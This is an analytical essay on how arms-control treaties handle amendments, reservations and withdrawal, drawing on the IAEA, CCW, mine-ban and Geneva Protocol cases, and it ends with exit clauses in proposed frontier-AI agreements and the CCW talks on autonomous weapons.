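The two quick amendments needed a fixed and fairly small number of ratifications. Under the CCW's rules, as reprinted by the Pacific islands legal database PacLII, a protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents. The slow amendments needed a share of a large membership. Five cases can't prove that the threshold caused the difference in speed, but the gap in the number of ratifications needed makes it very likely. The low threshold also meant that the mines amendment at first bound only about twenty states. By the end of 2000 it bound 57, a little over half of today's 107.

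The IAEA's board amendment has fared worst. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), a report by the Director General, counted 68 of the 120 acceptances needed as of June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70. At the recent pace of about two a year, the remaining 50 would take about 25 more years.

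Part of the trouble is that the number of acceptances required rises by two for every three states that join the agency, and new members have no particular reason to hurry. By the end of 2004, 41 of the IAEA's roughly 138 members had accepted the amendment, which left it some 51 acceptances short. Twenty-one years and 29 acceptances later, it is 50 short. Freezing the required number, as the nuclear ban treaty does, would have helped without solving the problem, because two thirds of the roughly 130 members in 1999 is about 87, and only 70 have accepted. Besides the 120 acceptances now needed, the amendment's own terms require the members to agree on a list that places every state in a regional group.

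Earlier changes to the IAEA's board went faster, though each took longer than the one before. The first took from 1961 to January 1963, the second from 1970 to June 1973, and the third from 1984 to December 1989. The end dates come from the IAEA's edition of its statute. The agency's membership was growing throughout, so the number of governments that had to act grew too.

### What holds governments up

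Parliaments account for some of the delay, especially where a country needs new criminal laws before it can ratify. The original convention on nuclear material dealt mostly with shipments between countries, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The 2005 amendment extended it to domestic storage and use and added new offences. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2008, but Congress did not pass the laws needed to implement it until June 2015. The United States ratified it the next month, ten years after a conference where no one opposed the text.

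Amendments often stall because governments give ratification low priority. On the day the IAEA's members approved the change to the board, they also approved a switch from annual to two-year budgets. According to the IAEA, that amendment is not in force either, probably because few governments feel strongly about the length of a budget cycle and ratifying the change has never been a priority. Malta accepted the board amendment within three months and the Netherlands within three years, while neighbouring Belgium took until January 2022. The Director General has tried to encourage acceptance through reminders in bilateral meetings, an event at the agency's yearly conference, leaflets and help with legislation. There were four acceptances in the two years before his 2025 report.

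Self-interest explains some of the holdouts. A larger board gives smaller states more chances of a seat and dilutes the influence of the countries that nearly always have one. Russia, China, India and the United States, which is the depositary, do not appear on the list of acceptances. But Britain, France and Japan are in much the same position, and all three accepted by 2001, so self-interest can't fully explain the holdouts.

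A government may also wait because its rivals are waiting. This motive is hard to document because no foreign ministry gives it as the reason for a delay. It should matter more, though, for limits on weapons than for seats on a board.

Long delays can defeat an amendment even if nobody opposes it. One amendment to the Kyoto Protocol would have given Belarus an emissions target for 2008 to 2012. The United Nations' *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* lists 30 parties to it, far fewer than the required three quarters of the Protocol's parties. The amendment is still open for ratification, although its target period ended long ago.

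Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers drafters a partial remedy by allowing states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The same rules extend to amendments, so the conference that adopts a change can invite the parties to observe it at once. A state can end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to ratify. This arrangement suits a change in reporting forms, but few governments will destroy weapons when their rivals can end the same commitment simply by giving notice.

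A drafter could also require the parties to review any amendment that has not taken effect after five years. They could then lower the number of ratifications needed for the next attempt, rewrite the text or abandon it. The IAEA's conference has asked for a progress report on a pending amendment about every two years since 1999, and has mostly responded by encouraging members to accept it.

### Two mines protocols side by side

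The CCW's original mines protocol of 1980 did little to stop the spread of landmines, and UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* gives this worsening problem as the reason states reopened the protocol. The amended version of 1996 requires the parties to a conflict to clear their mines afterwards. It also requires anti-personnel mines to self-destruct unless they lie in a marked, fenced and guarded minefield. Unlike the original, it also covers civil wars.

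As the ICRC explains, a party to the original protocol has to declare explicitly that it accepts the 1996 version, even though that text is worded as a replacement. Its first article declares the old protocol "hereby amended" and sets out the new wording in full. Governments that made no declaration stayed under the 1980 rules, several of them for years.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* shows that the amended text took effect for China in May 1999, for the United States in November 1999, and for Russia in September 2005. The old protocol therefore governed relations between the United States and Russia for almost six more years. Russia was one of 19 non-members with observer status at the amended protocol's fourth annual conference in 2002, according to the United Nations. The delay mattered because Russian forces were laying mines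 in Chechnya in those years, and only the amended text covered that kind of internal war.

The amended protocol took effect for two other rivals, Pakistan and India, less than six months apart, in September 1999 and March 2000. Accepting it was probably easier because neither had to give up mines altogether, but the case shows that opt-in amendments need not leave hostile neighbours under different rules for long.

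Even states bound by the same text could have different obligations at the same time. An annex let each party defer some technical requirements, such as self-destruction, for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. China and Belarus used this option, and Hungary explicitly declined it. A rule adopted in 1996 could therefore leave some older mines unaffected until the end of 2007. The deferral probably helped persuade China to join, since it had large stocks to modify or replace.

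The two protocols still coexist. Mexico and Cuba, for example, belong to the 1980 original but have not accepted the amended version. The United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025), from that year's annual conference, asks members to keep contacting such states so that the parties can eventually terminate the 1980 text, but says this should happen only with the consent of that text's parties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires every party's consent to end a treaty that has no termination rule of its own.

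The original treaty might provide that its text lapses once, say, four fifths of the parties have ratified an amended version. But a state that had not ratified the amendment would then have no obligations, which may be worse than keeping its old ones. Keeping the 1980 protocol in force is untidy, but it leaves Mexico and Cuba still bound by some rules on mines.

### When different rules for different states are tolerable

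Opt-in amendments let willing states go first, which can prevent long delays. The mines protocol's new text would not have taken effect until 2005 if it had needed Russia's ratification, as the NPT's rule would require. The chemical treaty's rule requires ratification by every state that supported an amendment, so one slow parliament could still be holding up the text today.

When an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, the loss depends on how much a state's gain from following the rule relies on its rivals following it too. For many protective rules, the gain relies on this little or not at all. A country that fences its minefields protects its own farmers even if its neighbor leaves minefields unfenced. A country that guards its uranium better is less likely to have it stolen. Everyone would be safer still if the remaining states joined, because a thief can go to the worst-guarded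 store, but the states that ratify early are no worse off for doing so. Parallel versions of such rules complicate legal work but do little other harm.

The case for opt-in is less clear for inspections. A state that accepts more of them reassures its neighbours, and may want to do so even if they don't reciprocate, but it also reveals more about its forces than it learns in return. Opt-in probably works where the inspected sites are civilian, as most nuclear plants are, but less well at missile bases.

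A state usually loses too much by accepting a lower numerical limit that doesn't bind its rival. Suppose the drone treaty's limit falls from 100 to 50 only for the parties that ratify. A state might accept having fewer drones than the holdouts if it is on good terms with all of them, but it almost certainly won't ratify if its main rival is among them, and the rival can reason the same way.

A drafter can deal with this by making the cut take effect only when the states that fear each other have all ratified. The NPT's rule is a crude version of this, requiring ratification by more than thirty specified states. The drone treaty could require far fewer, perhaps only the parties with more than fifty armed drones on the day of the vote. Those parties would all start to disarm on the same day, but any of them could block the cut by never ratifying. This would restore at ratification the veto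 that a group majority would have removed from the vote.

Another way is to let each state decide whether its obligations depend on others joining. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America does roughly this. It takes full effect only when every state in the region and the outside nuclear powers have joined its various parts, but a state that ratifies may waive that condition and start at once. Most did. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, partly because Argentina had not ratified, and stayed unbound until both countries brought the treaty into force for themselves in 1994. This approach let willing states start early without forcing any state to disarm alone, but Brazil's conditional ratification did very little for 26 years.

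Amendments to the rules for a treaty's own institutions have to bind all members, including those that don't accept them. A board can't have 35 members for some states and 43 for others, and an inspectorate can't run on two budgets. This is why amendments to the IAEA's statute, which is mostly a set of rules for running an agency, bind every member.

A treaty that contains both kinds of rule can treat them differently. In the 1940s, the constitution of the International Refugee Organization made amendments binding on all members once two thirds had accepted them, except that an amendment "involving new obligations for members" bound only those that accepted it. States may disagree about which changes create new obligations, and the constitution sent such disputes to the International Court of Justice. For a quicker answer, a drafter could have the conference classify each amendment when adopting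 it, by the same majority.

An amendment's deadlines can also reward states for ratifying late. The mine-ban treaty, reprinted as *Convention of the Prohibition of the Use Stockpiling Production and Transfer* (2018), gives each party ten years to clear its mined areas, counted from the day the treaty takes effect for that party. This is fair for mine clearance, since a new party needs as much time to find its mines as earlier parties did. In an arms cut, the same wording would let a state that ratifies five years late keep its extra weapons five years longer. The drone treaty should set a calendar date by which every party to the amendment must be down to 50, however recently it ratified.

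## Banning reservations and allowing withdrawal

Opt-in amendments let a state refuse later changes to a treaty, but most weapons treaties since the 1990s forbid reservations, which would let it refuse part of the original text. A state that can't accept the whole text must therefore stay out or, if it has already joined, withdraw. Between September 2024 and August 2025, five European states gave six notices of withdrawal from treaties on mines or cluster munitions, and Ukraine tried to suspend one of these treaties without leaving it.

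### What reservations did to the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has 146 parties according to AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol*, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Its text makes no exception for a country responding to a gas attack, but many governments added one by reservation when they joined. The usual reservation, quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), said that the state would be bound only towards other parties, and would stop being bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban.

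The first part of the reservation changed little, since the Protocol was already a contract among its members. The second turned a ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first, which is how NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the treaty's effect. France made a reservation of this kind when it ratified in 1926, and ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists both parts for the Soviet Union (1928) and Britain (1930). The United States joined only in 1975, and kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

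Because reservations are reciprocal, they also changed the position of states that made none. Sweden joined in 1930 without a reservation, but in a war with Britain it could have relied on Britain's exception too. Between Sweden and Switzerland, which also made no reservation, the full ban applied. The usual reservation also referred to allies, so if one member of a coalition used gas, an enemy with that reservation was free to use it against the others.

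A promise not to use gas first also gives a government a reason to keep a stockpile, because it can't retaliate without one. Defenders of the reservations can answer that France and Britain might not have joined on stricter terms, and that fear of retaliation probably helped keep gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. Both points may well be right, although the fear would have existed even without the Protocol.

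The later treaties on biological and chemical weapons removed the exception for retaliation. Their parties promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaties ban, and each makes that commitment separately, so another state's breach doesn't release it. A state that may not possess biological weapons could hardly keep a right to retaliate with them. Most parties have now withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, according to The Trench.

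### The test of object and purpose

The Vienna Convention's default test for a reservation is whether it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The test comes from a 1951 opinion of the International Court of Justice on the Genocide Convention. Some states had objected to others' reservations, and the Court concluded that a state that made such a reservation could still count as a party if the reservation met this test.

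The International Law Commission's 2011 guide to reservations made the test more precise. A reservation fails the test if it affects an essential element that is necessary to the treaty's general scheme, in a way that undermines the reason for having the treaty.

Under the drone treaty, a reservation giving one state three extra months to file its yearly report would pass. A reservation raising that state's limit from 100 drones to 130 would almost certainly fail, because the limit is the point of the treaty. The naval power's exemption for ship-based drones is harder to judge, because the limit would still restrain it if it kept five drones at sea but would restrain it very little if it kept 300 there.

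Usually no court applies the test, so each party judges for itself and two parties can reach opposite answers. When Switzerland joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1976, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment counts as designed for delivering germs. The United States objected that a state should not decide this alone, and no tribunal ever ruled on the dispute.

### Four ways to write the clause

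The table compares the reservation clauses of seven treaties, along with their terms for withdrawal.

| Treaty | Reservations | Notice of withdrawal | Grounds for withdrawal | If the state is at war when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-ban, cluster-munitions | None to the articles | 6 months | Any, with a full explanation | Stays bound until the conflict ends |
| TPNW | None to the articles | 12 months | Extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests | Stays bound until it is no longer in a conflict |
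| Chemical Weapons Convention | None to the articles; to the annexes only if compatible | 90 days | Extraordinary events, as in the TPNW | No rule |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Allowed if compatible | 90 days | Any | No rule |
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention | No clause | 3 months | Extraordinary events, as in the TPNW | No rule |

A full ban on reservations is the easiest rule to apply because nobody has to argue about whether a reservation fits the treaty's purpose. It suits a treaty that forbids a whole class of weapon, since nearly any exemption would defeat the treaty's aim. But a ban also keeps some states from joining. During the 1997 landmine negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and did not join when the other states refused.

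The chemical treaty is slightly looser about reservations to its annexes, which hold the detailed procedures for inspections. A state whose constitution restricts searches, for example, might exempt itself from one procedure and still accept the ban and the inspectors. A drafter who copies this clause has to be careful about what goes into the annexes. If the drone treaty put its limit of 100 in an annex to make it easier to change, states could also exempt themselves from the limit more easily.

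The Arms Trade Treaty regulates a lawful trade in which exporters have different licensing systems, so a ban on reservations might have kept many of them from joining. Its reservations clause essentially repeats the Vienna Convention's default test. Much the same test applies to treaties that don't mention reservations, although it applies to the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention as customary law because both took effect before the Vienna Convention did in 1980. An explicit clause is still useful because hesitant governments can see from it that they may ask for an exemption.

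### Reservations under another name

When ratifying a treaty, a government may attach an interpretative declaration, which states how it understands a provision. Bans on reservations don't normally forbid these declarations. But the Vienna Convention defines a reservation by its effect, "however phrased or named", so a declaration that removes part of a state's obligation is a reservation.

The mine-ban treaty shows how hard it can be to tell a reservation from a clarification. It forbids a party to assist anyone in an act that the treaty bans, which was awkward for NATO members because their American ally had kept its mines. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that taking part in joint operations with a state outside the treaty did not by itself count as assistance. Canada and Australia made similar statements. Britain only clarified the text if "assist" already had that narrower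 meaning; otherwise it made a reservation, which the treaty prohibits, and the treaty has no court to decide which it was.

Where a court can rule on a treaty, a state can't escape the limits on reservations by calling its reservation a declaration. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated a Swiss "interpretative declaration" as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the full obligation.

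A government can also exempt itself from part of a treaty through domestic measures. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to send samples to approved laboratories abroad. When the US Senate consented to ratification in 1997, it attached a condition that no sample collected in the United States may leave the country for analysis. The condition had much the same effect as a reservation, but other governments had no formal way to object to it as one.

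The cluster-munitions convention covers joint operations in its text. Article 21 allows parties to cooperate militarily with states outside the treaty that might use the weapon, and lists what parties still may not do. Campaigners disliked the concession, but it applies equally to every party, and states could read it before ratifying. A drafter who expects several allies to file the same declaration should probably address the issue in the treaty text too.

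### All of the treaty, but none of the amendments

A ban on reservations looks inconsistent with opt-in amendments. A state joining the nuclear ban treaty must accept every article, yet it may decline any later amendment. Suppose the drone treaty has the same two rules. No state may join with a limit of 130 drones while the rest have 100. But if the others later cut their limit to 50, a state that doesn't ratify the cut may keep 100. It could then have 50 more drones than the others, a larger advantage than the 30 it would have gained from the banned reservation.

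Banning reservations while letting each state opt in to amendments makes more sense as a rule about consent than about equality. A state that makes a reservation takes on less than the others accepted, whereas a state that declines an amendment is still bound by everything it promised. The other parties can also hold back their own ratifications of an amendment until their rivals act. The ban thus protects members from a newcomer's exemptions, and the opt-in rule protects them from duties they never accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects consent differently, by binding every party to amendments but letting any party vote one down.

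Banning reservations and allowing withdrawal make sense together as a bargain, though it's less certain that negotiators planned them that way. The reservation clauses of the mine-ban, cluster-munitions and nuclear ban treaties are nearly identical, which suggests that drafters reused wording that had worked before.

A ban on reservations has a gap when the parties adopt several amendments at once. If a lower limit, new inspections and stricter reporting are separate amendments, a state can ratify only the reporting, which has the same effect as making two reservations to the revised treaty. If the parties combine the changes into one amendment, each state has to accept or reject all of them, but more states may reject them. A drafter could let the conference decide at adoption which changes belong together.

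### Six notices of withdrawal

If a treaty bans reservations, a party that can no longer accept the original text can only leave. If the treaty also has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

| State | Treaty | Ratified or acceded | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
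|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mine ban | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mine ban | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mine ban | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine ban | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine ban | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

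Lithuania's first withdrawal, from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, was also the first by any state from a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Convention's *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania's Deposit of Instrument* (2024). Lithuania had never made, stored or used cluster munitions. It explained in its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), that it had signed early in the hope that every state in the region would follow. One of those states, Russia, had stayed out, invaded Ukraine and used the weapon widely there. Lithuania also argued that newer cluster munitions leave fewer unexploded bomblets.

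All five states that left the mine-ban treaty cited worsening security, and four of them named Russia. Estonia said in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) that it wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action". Latvia had finished destroying its mines in 2010 but had since concluded that nothing else could replace them, according to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025). Poland argued in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" created by Poland's restraint. Finland said in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025) that it had to be ready for long, large-scale warfare and wanted anti-personnel mines available again.

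The explanations are full enough to satisfy the treaty, which requires reasons but gives no one the power to reject them. The six-month notice period probably had little effect on the decisions either, since the states had already taken more than three years after the 2022 invasion to reach them.

These states are still bound by some rules on mines after leaving. Lithuania confirmed that it would keep to the 1996 mines protocol of the CCW, according to the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). Russia has also been bound by that protocol since 2005, so the two neighbours now have the same treaty rules on mines. These rules are much weaker than the ones Lithuania gave up.

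About 162 states remain in the mine-ban treaty, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. But Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report on the latest Landmine Monitor, adds that Poland and Finland are preparing to return mines to their arsenals.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it is at war, and under Article 20 its withdrawal would take effect only when the fighting ended. The government announced a decision to withdraw at the end of June 2025, but in July it notified the depositary of a suspension instead. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) prints a single sentence in which Ukraine suspends the treaty's operation as of 17 July, "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention. Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that parliament backed the suspension with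 299 votes and that it will last until Russia's aggression has completely stopped.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) describes a draft Ukrainian law that gives the fuller argument for suspension. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and argued that it could not have foreseen Russia's invasion.

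Human Rights Watch replied that the parties accepted the ban "under any circumstances", and that any state joining a weapons treaty can foresee some war. It also cited Article 73, under which the Vienna Convention does not settle questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities. This argument is weaker, because Article 73 stops Ukraine from relying on Article 62 but leaves open whether Ukraine remains bound. The mine-ban treaty's own wording is the better argument, because a rule that keeps a state bound until its war is over would be pointless if the state could suspend its obligations in the meantime.

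The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reminded the parties in 2025 that the treaty's negotiators had considered and rejected a temporary exception for conflicts with states outside the treaty. In December 2025 the meeting of the parties affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines*.

Ukraine therefore remains legally bound, and by August 2026 it had still not submitted a notice of withdrawal. However, the clause has not stopped it from using, making and stockpiling mines. Mine Action Review calls these the most serious violations in the treaty's history, while noting that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. The clause did preserve Ukraine's obligation to clear its land, which it currently has until December 2033 to do.

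The clause may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early, because a state that thinks it may need mines in a war must complete its withdrawal before the war starts. None of the five governments gave this as a reason, but ignoring it would have been imprudent.

### Would reservations have kept them in?

Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, argued that his country must not accept limits "that the adversary does not observe", as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). A reservation like those to the Geneva Protocol seems to address exactly this complaint. If Estonia had been bound only towards other parties, it could have laid mines against Russian troops without leaving the treaty.

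But the mine-ban treaty also forbids making and storing mines, and those bans can't depend on what an enemy does. To be of any help, the reservation would have to cover production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. That would leave very little of the ban, so the reservation would almost certainly fail the compatibility test.

Timing is another obstacle, because a state makes a reservation when it joins. These five joined between 2003 and 2012, when their governments thought they could do without mines, so they would have had to reserve a right they didn't expect to need. A state can sometimes leave and rejoin with a reservation, as Bolivia did with the 1961 drugs convention to protect coca chewing, but only if the treaty allows reservations.

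Reservations would therefore probably have kept these states as members without keeping their territory free of mines. Membership has some value, since a state that stays must still report, clear old minefields and help victims. But other parties, including some with no threatening neighbour, could have claimed the same exemption. The Geneva Protocol's record suggests many would have.

A better answer for a treaty with numerical limits is an exception in the main text that every party can use under stated conditions. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a party that thought a non-member's shipbuilding threatened its security could exceed its own limits after telling the other parties by how much, and they could then increase theirs in proportion. In 1938, Britain, France and the United States used a similar clause in the 1936 naval treaty to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000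 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not disclose its plans. The clause kept the treaty in force for a while, but with bigger battleships. The drone treaty could allow a party to match, one for one, the long-range drones of a neighbour outside the treaty. A total ban cannot be adjusted in this way, so its parties are more likely to leave.

### Exit from agreements on frontier AI

Most proposals to limit advanced AI give more detail on the restrictions than on how they would end. Finke (2026) addresses how they would end in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping the computing power used to train a model, and that some weaker AI powers have not. He also assumes that the signatories can't shut down one another's data centres, so a state complies mainly to protect its reputation.

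His survey of earlier arms and environmental agreements found none that specified when its goal would be met and its restrictions could end. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. He then judges conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the danger, how much freedom they leave each state, whether everyone can tell when they are met, and whether past treaties have used them successfully. No option does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but isn't tied to the danger, and developers may spend the last months preparing to race. Proof of progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but there is no agreement yet on what would count as proof.

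Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw at any time because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

He chose a four-month notice period because he fears that a state outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to match the leaders and start to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gives notice when construction begins would be out of the agreement by the time the data centre is finished. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied had shorter notice periods.

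This reasoning omits the states that remain in the treaty, for which the notice period serves as a warning. Four months gives them little time to respond if the departing state is their main rival rather than a small outsider. The figure will also become outdated quickly if construction speeds up. The fear is still realistic, since members of the mine-ban treaty similarly left because a dangerous neighbour had never joined.

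If no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But any party could end that treaty with two years' notice, without giving a reason, once its initial term of about 14 years was nearly over, and Japan did so. The naval treaty is better evidence for a long minimum term and a long notice period than for offering no way to withdraw.

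A draft by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. The state also gives up its right to AI infrastructure, and if it later engages in dangerous AI activities, the others may take what the draft calls protective actions. The commentary suggests keeping important infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner left.

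Treaty law permits this, since the Vienna Convention releases a departing state from future obligations only if the treaty does not provide otherwise. It also makes sense if one state's AI could endanger everyone, because that state's departure would then endanger everyone too. But a government that decides to leave may refuse to cooperate during the final year, so the clause depends on the other states being able and willing to enforce it. If, as Finke assumes, they can't shut down its data centres, the clause would be very hard to enforce. No state that signs could ever unilaterally regain its freedom to build, which makes the strict terms attractive to some states but may keep others from joining.

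## Making new rules when consensus fails

States that can't agree to change a treaty may still be able to add a protocol to it, or write a new treaty elsewhere. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) puts all its bans and restrictions in protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them when it joins. The parties can therefore deal with a new weapon without reopening the old rules, provided they agree to negotiate. In November 2026, after more than twelve years of talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, the parties did not agree to negotiate a protocol on these weapons.

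### What Article 8 requires

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may propose a protocol on a kind of conventional weapon that the existing protocols don't cover. The proposal goes to the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, who asks every party whether to hold a conference. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General must convene one promptly. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and a party that doesn't reply in effect counts as opposed. States outside the CCW may take full part in the conference, but they may only observe a conference on amendments.

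The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) reprints several versions of this rule that the negotiators considered. One required a majority of the parties, with a minimum of 18 and a maximum of 40. The final text kept the minimum but dropped the maximum, so calling a conference today takes 65 parties rather than 40. Some delegations also wanted the convention to take effect only after the five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it. Others objected to giving any group of states special rights, and the final text requires only 20 ratifications, from any states. The preamble merely calls it desirable for militarily significant states to join.

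Article 8 never mentions consensus, which comes from the way the parties run their meetings.

| Decision | What the treaty requires | What the parties do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conference on a new protocol | A majority of the parties, at least 18 | Take up proposals at review conferences and annual meetings instead |
| Start negotiations | No separate rule | Agree by consensus on a mandate for a group of experts |
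| Adopt the protocol | Adoption "in the same manner as this Convention" | Adopt by consensus |
| Bring it into force | Acceptance by 20 states, then six months | The same |
| Bind a particular state | That state's own acceptance | The same |

The drafters apparently expected review conferences to be rare, since Article 8 provides for one only if ten years pass without any other conference. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that the first, in 1995 and 1996, asked the parties to meet more often and to consider a five-year interval. These regular meetings, run by consensus, became the place where states propose protocols, and states seem never to have used the majority route.

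### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's best-known success is its protocol on blinding lasers, which the first review conference adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995. Sweden had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s, and the Red Cross had brought doctors and weapons experts together to study what battlefield lasers would do to the eye. The United States was developing such lasers and at first resisted a ban, but it changed its policy a few weeks before the conference. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight from a long distance.

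The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness as a combat function, but it does not ban making them. It also exempts blindness that occurs as a side effect of lawful uses, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. This narrow definition probably made agreement possible, because governments only had to give up a weapon that few soldiers had and many people found horrifying.

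The CCW's parties also agreed on their most recent protocol in November 2003, which requires them to clear unexploded shells and bombs after a war. They had given a group of experts its mandate only eleven months earlier. The mandate called for an "instrument" without requiring it to be binding, but the group produced a binding one. Supporters of the 2026 mandate can cite this precedent, although clearing old shells did not threaten military programmes as limits on autonomous weapons might.

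### How mines and cluster munitions left the CCW

The amended mines protocol of May 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments meeting in Ottawa to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria supplied a draft, and the states that wanted a ban negotiated the treaty in Oslo over three weeks in September 1997. The conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so the other states could outvote the United States, which weakened its request for an exception in Korea. By early December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states had signed.

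States banned cluster munitions in a similar way. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2006, a group of states asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement but didn't get one. Norway immediately announced talks of its own. Only states that endorsed a declaration of the group's aims could take full part in the final negotiations, which kept governments that opposed a ban from slowing the work. The participants adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, eighteen months after the review conference.

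The CCW's parties meanwhile went on negotiating their own protocol on cluster munitions. A 2011 draft, supported by the United States, would have banned those made before 1980 and let states use many newer ones. About fifty states rejected it, mostly because it was weaker than the treaty they had already joined. The United States reasonably argued that the draft would have removed large stocks held by countries that were never going to join the stronger treaty. Critics feared that a second, looser agreement would make the newer weapons look acceptable. Because the CCW works by consensus, states that had already adopted a stronger treaty outside it could block a rule for those that had not.

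### Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the parties and works by consensus. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The 2021 review conference extended the discussions but didn't authorise negotiations.

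The delegates even disagreed on the subject's name. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on the word "lethal". Brazil, Mexico, Norway and others wanted to drop it because the laws of war don't classify weapons by whether they kill. A treaty whose definition requires lethality might not cover a machine that attacks equipment or wounds people.

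In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). That wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Government of the Netherlands noted that this was the group's first three-year mandate, with a request to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group took until September 2026. The parties' annual meetings offered little help. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the 2025 meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

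Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a single draft that he revised between sessions over two and a half years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version of that draft, warned that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Under this rule, a government can accept one paragraph provisionally while it waits to see the others, but it can also reopen everything in the last week. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

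The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The fullest account of its contents is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article by the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 that draws on the official documents. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and can kill. This definition excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

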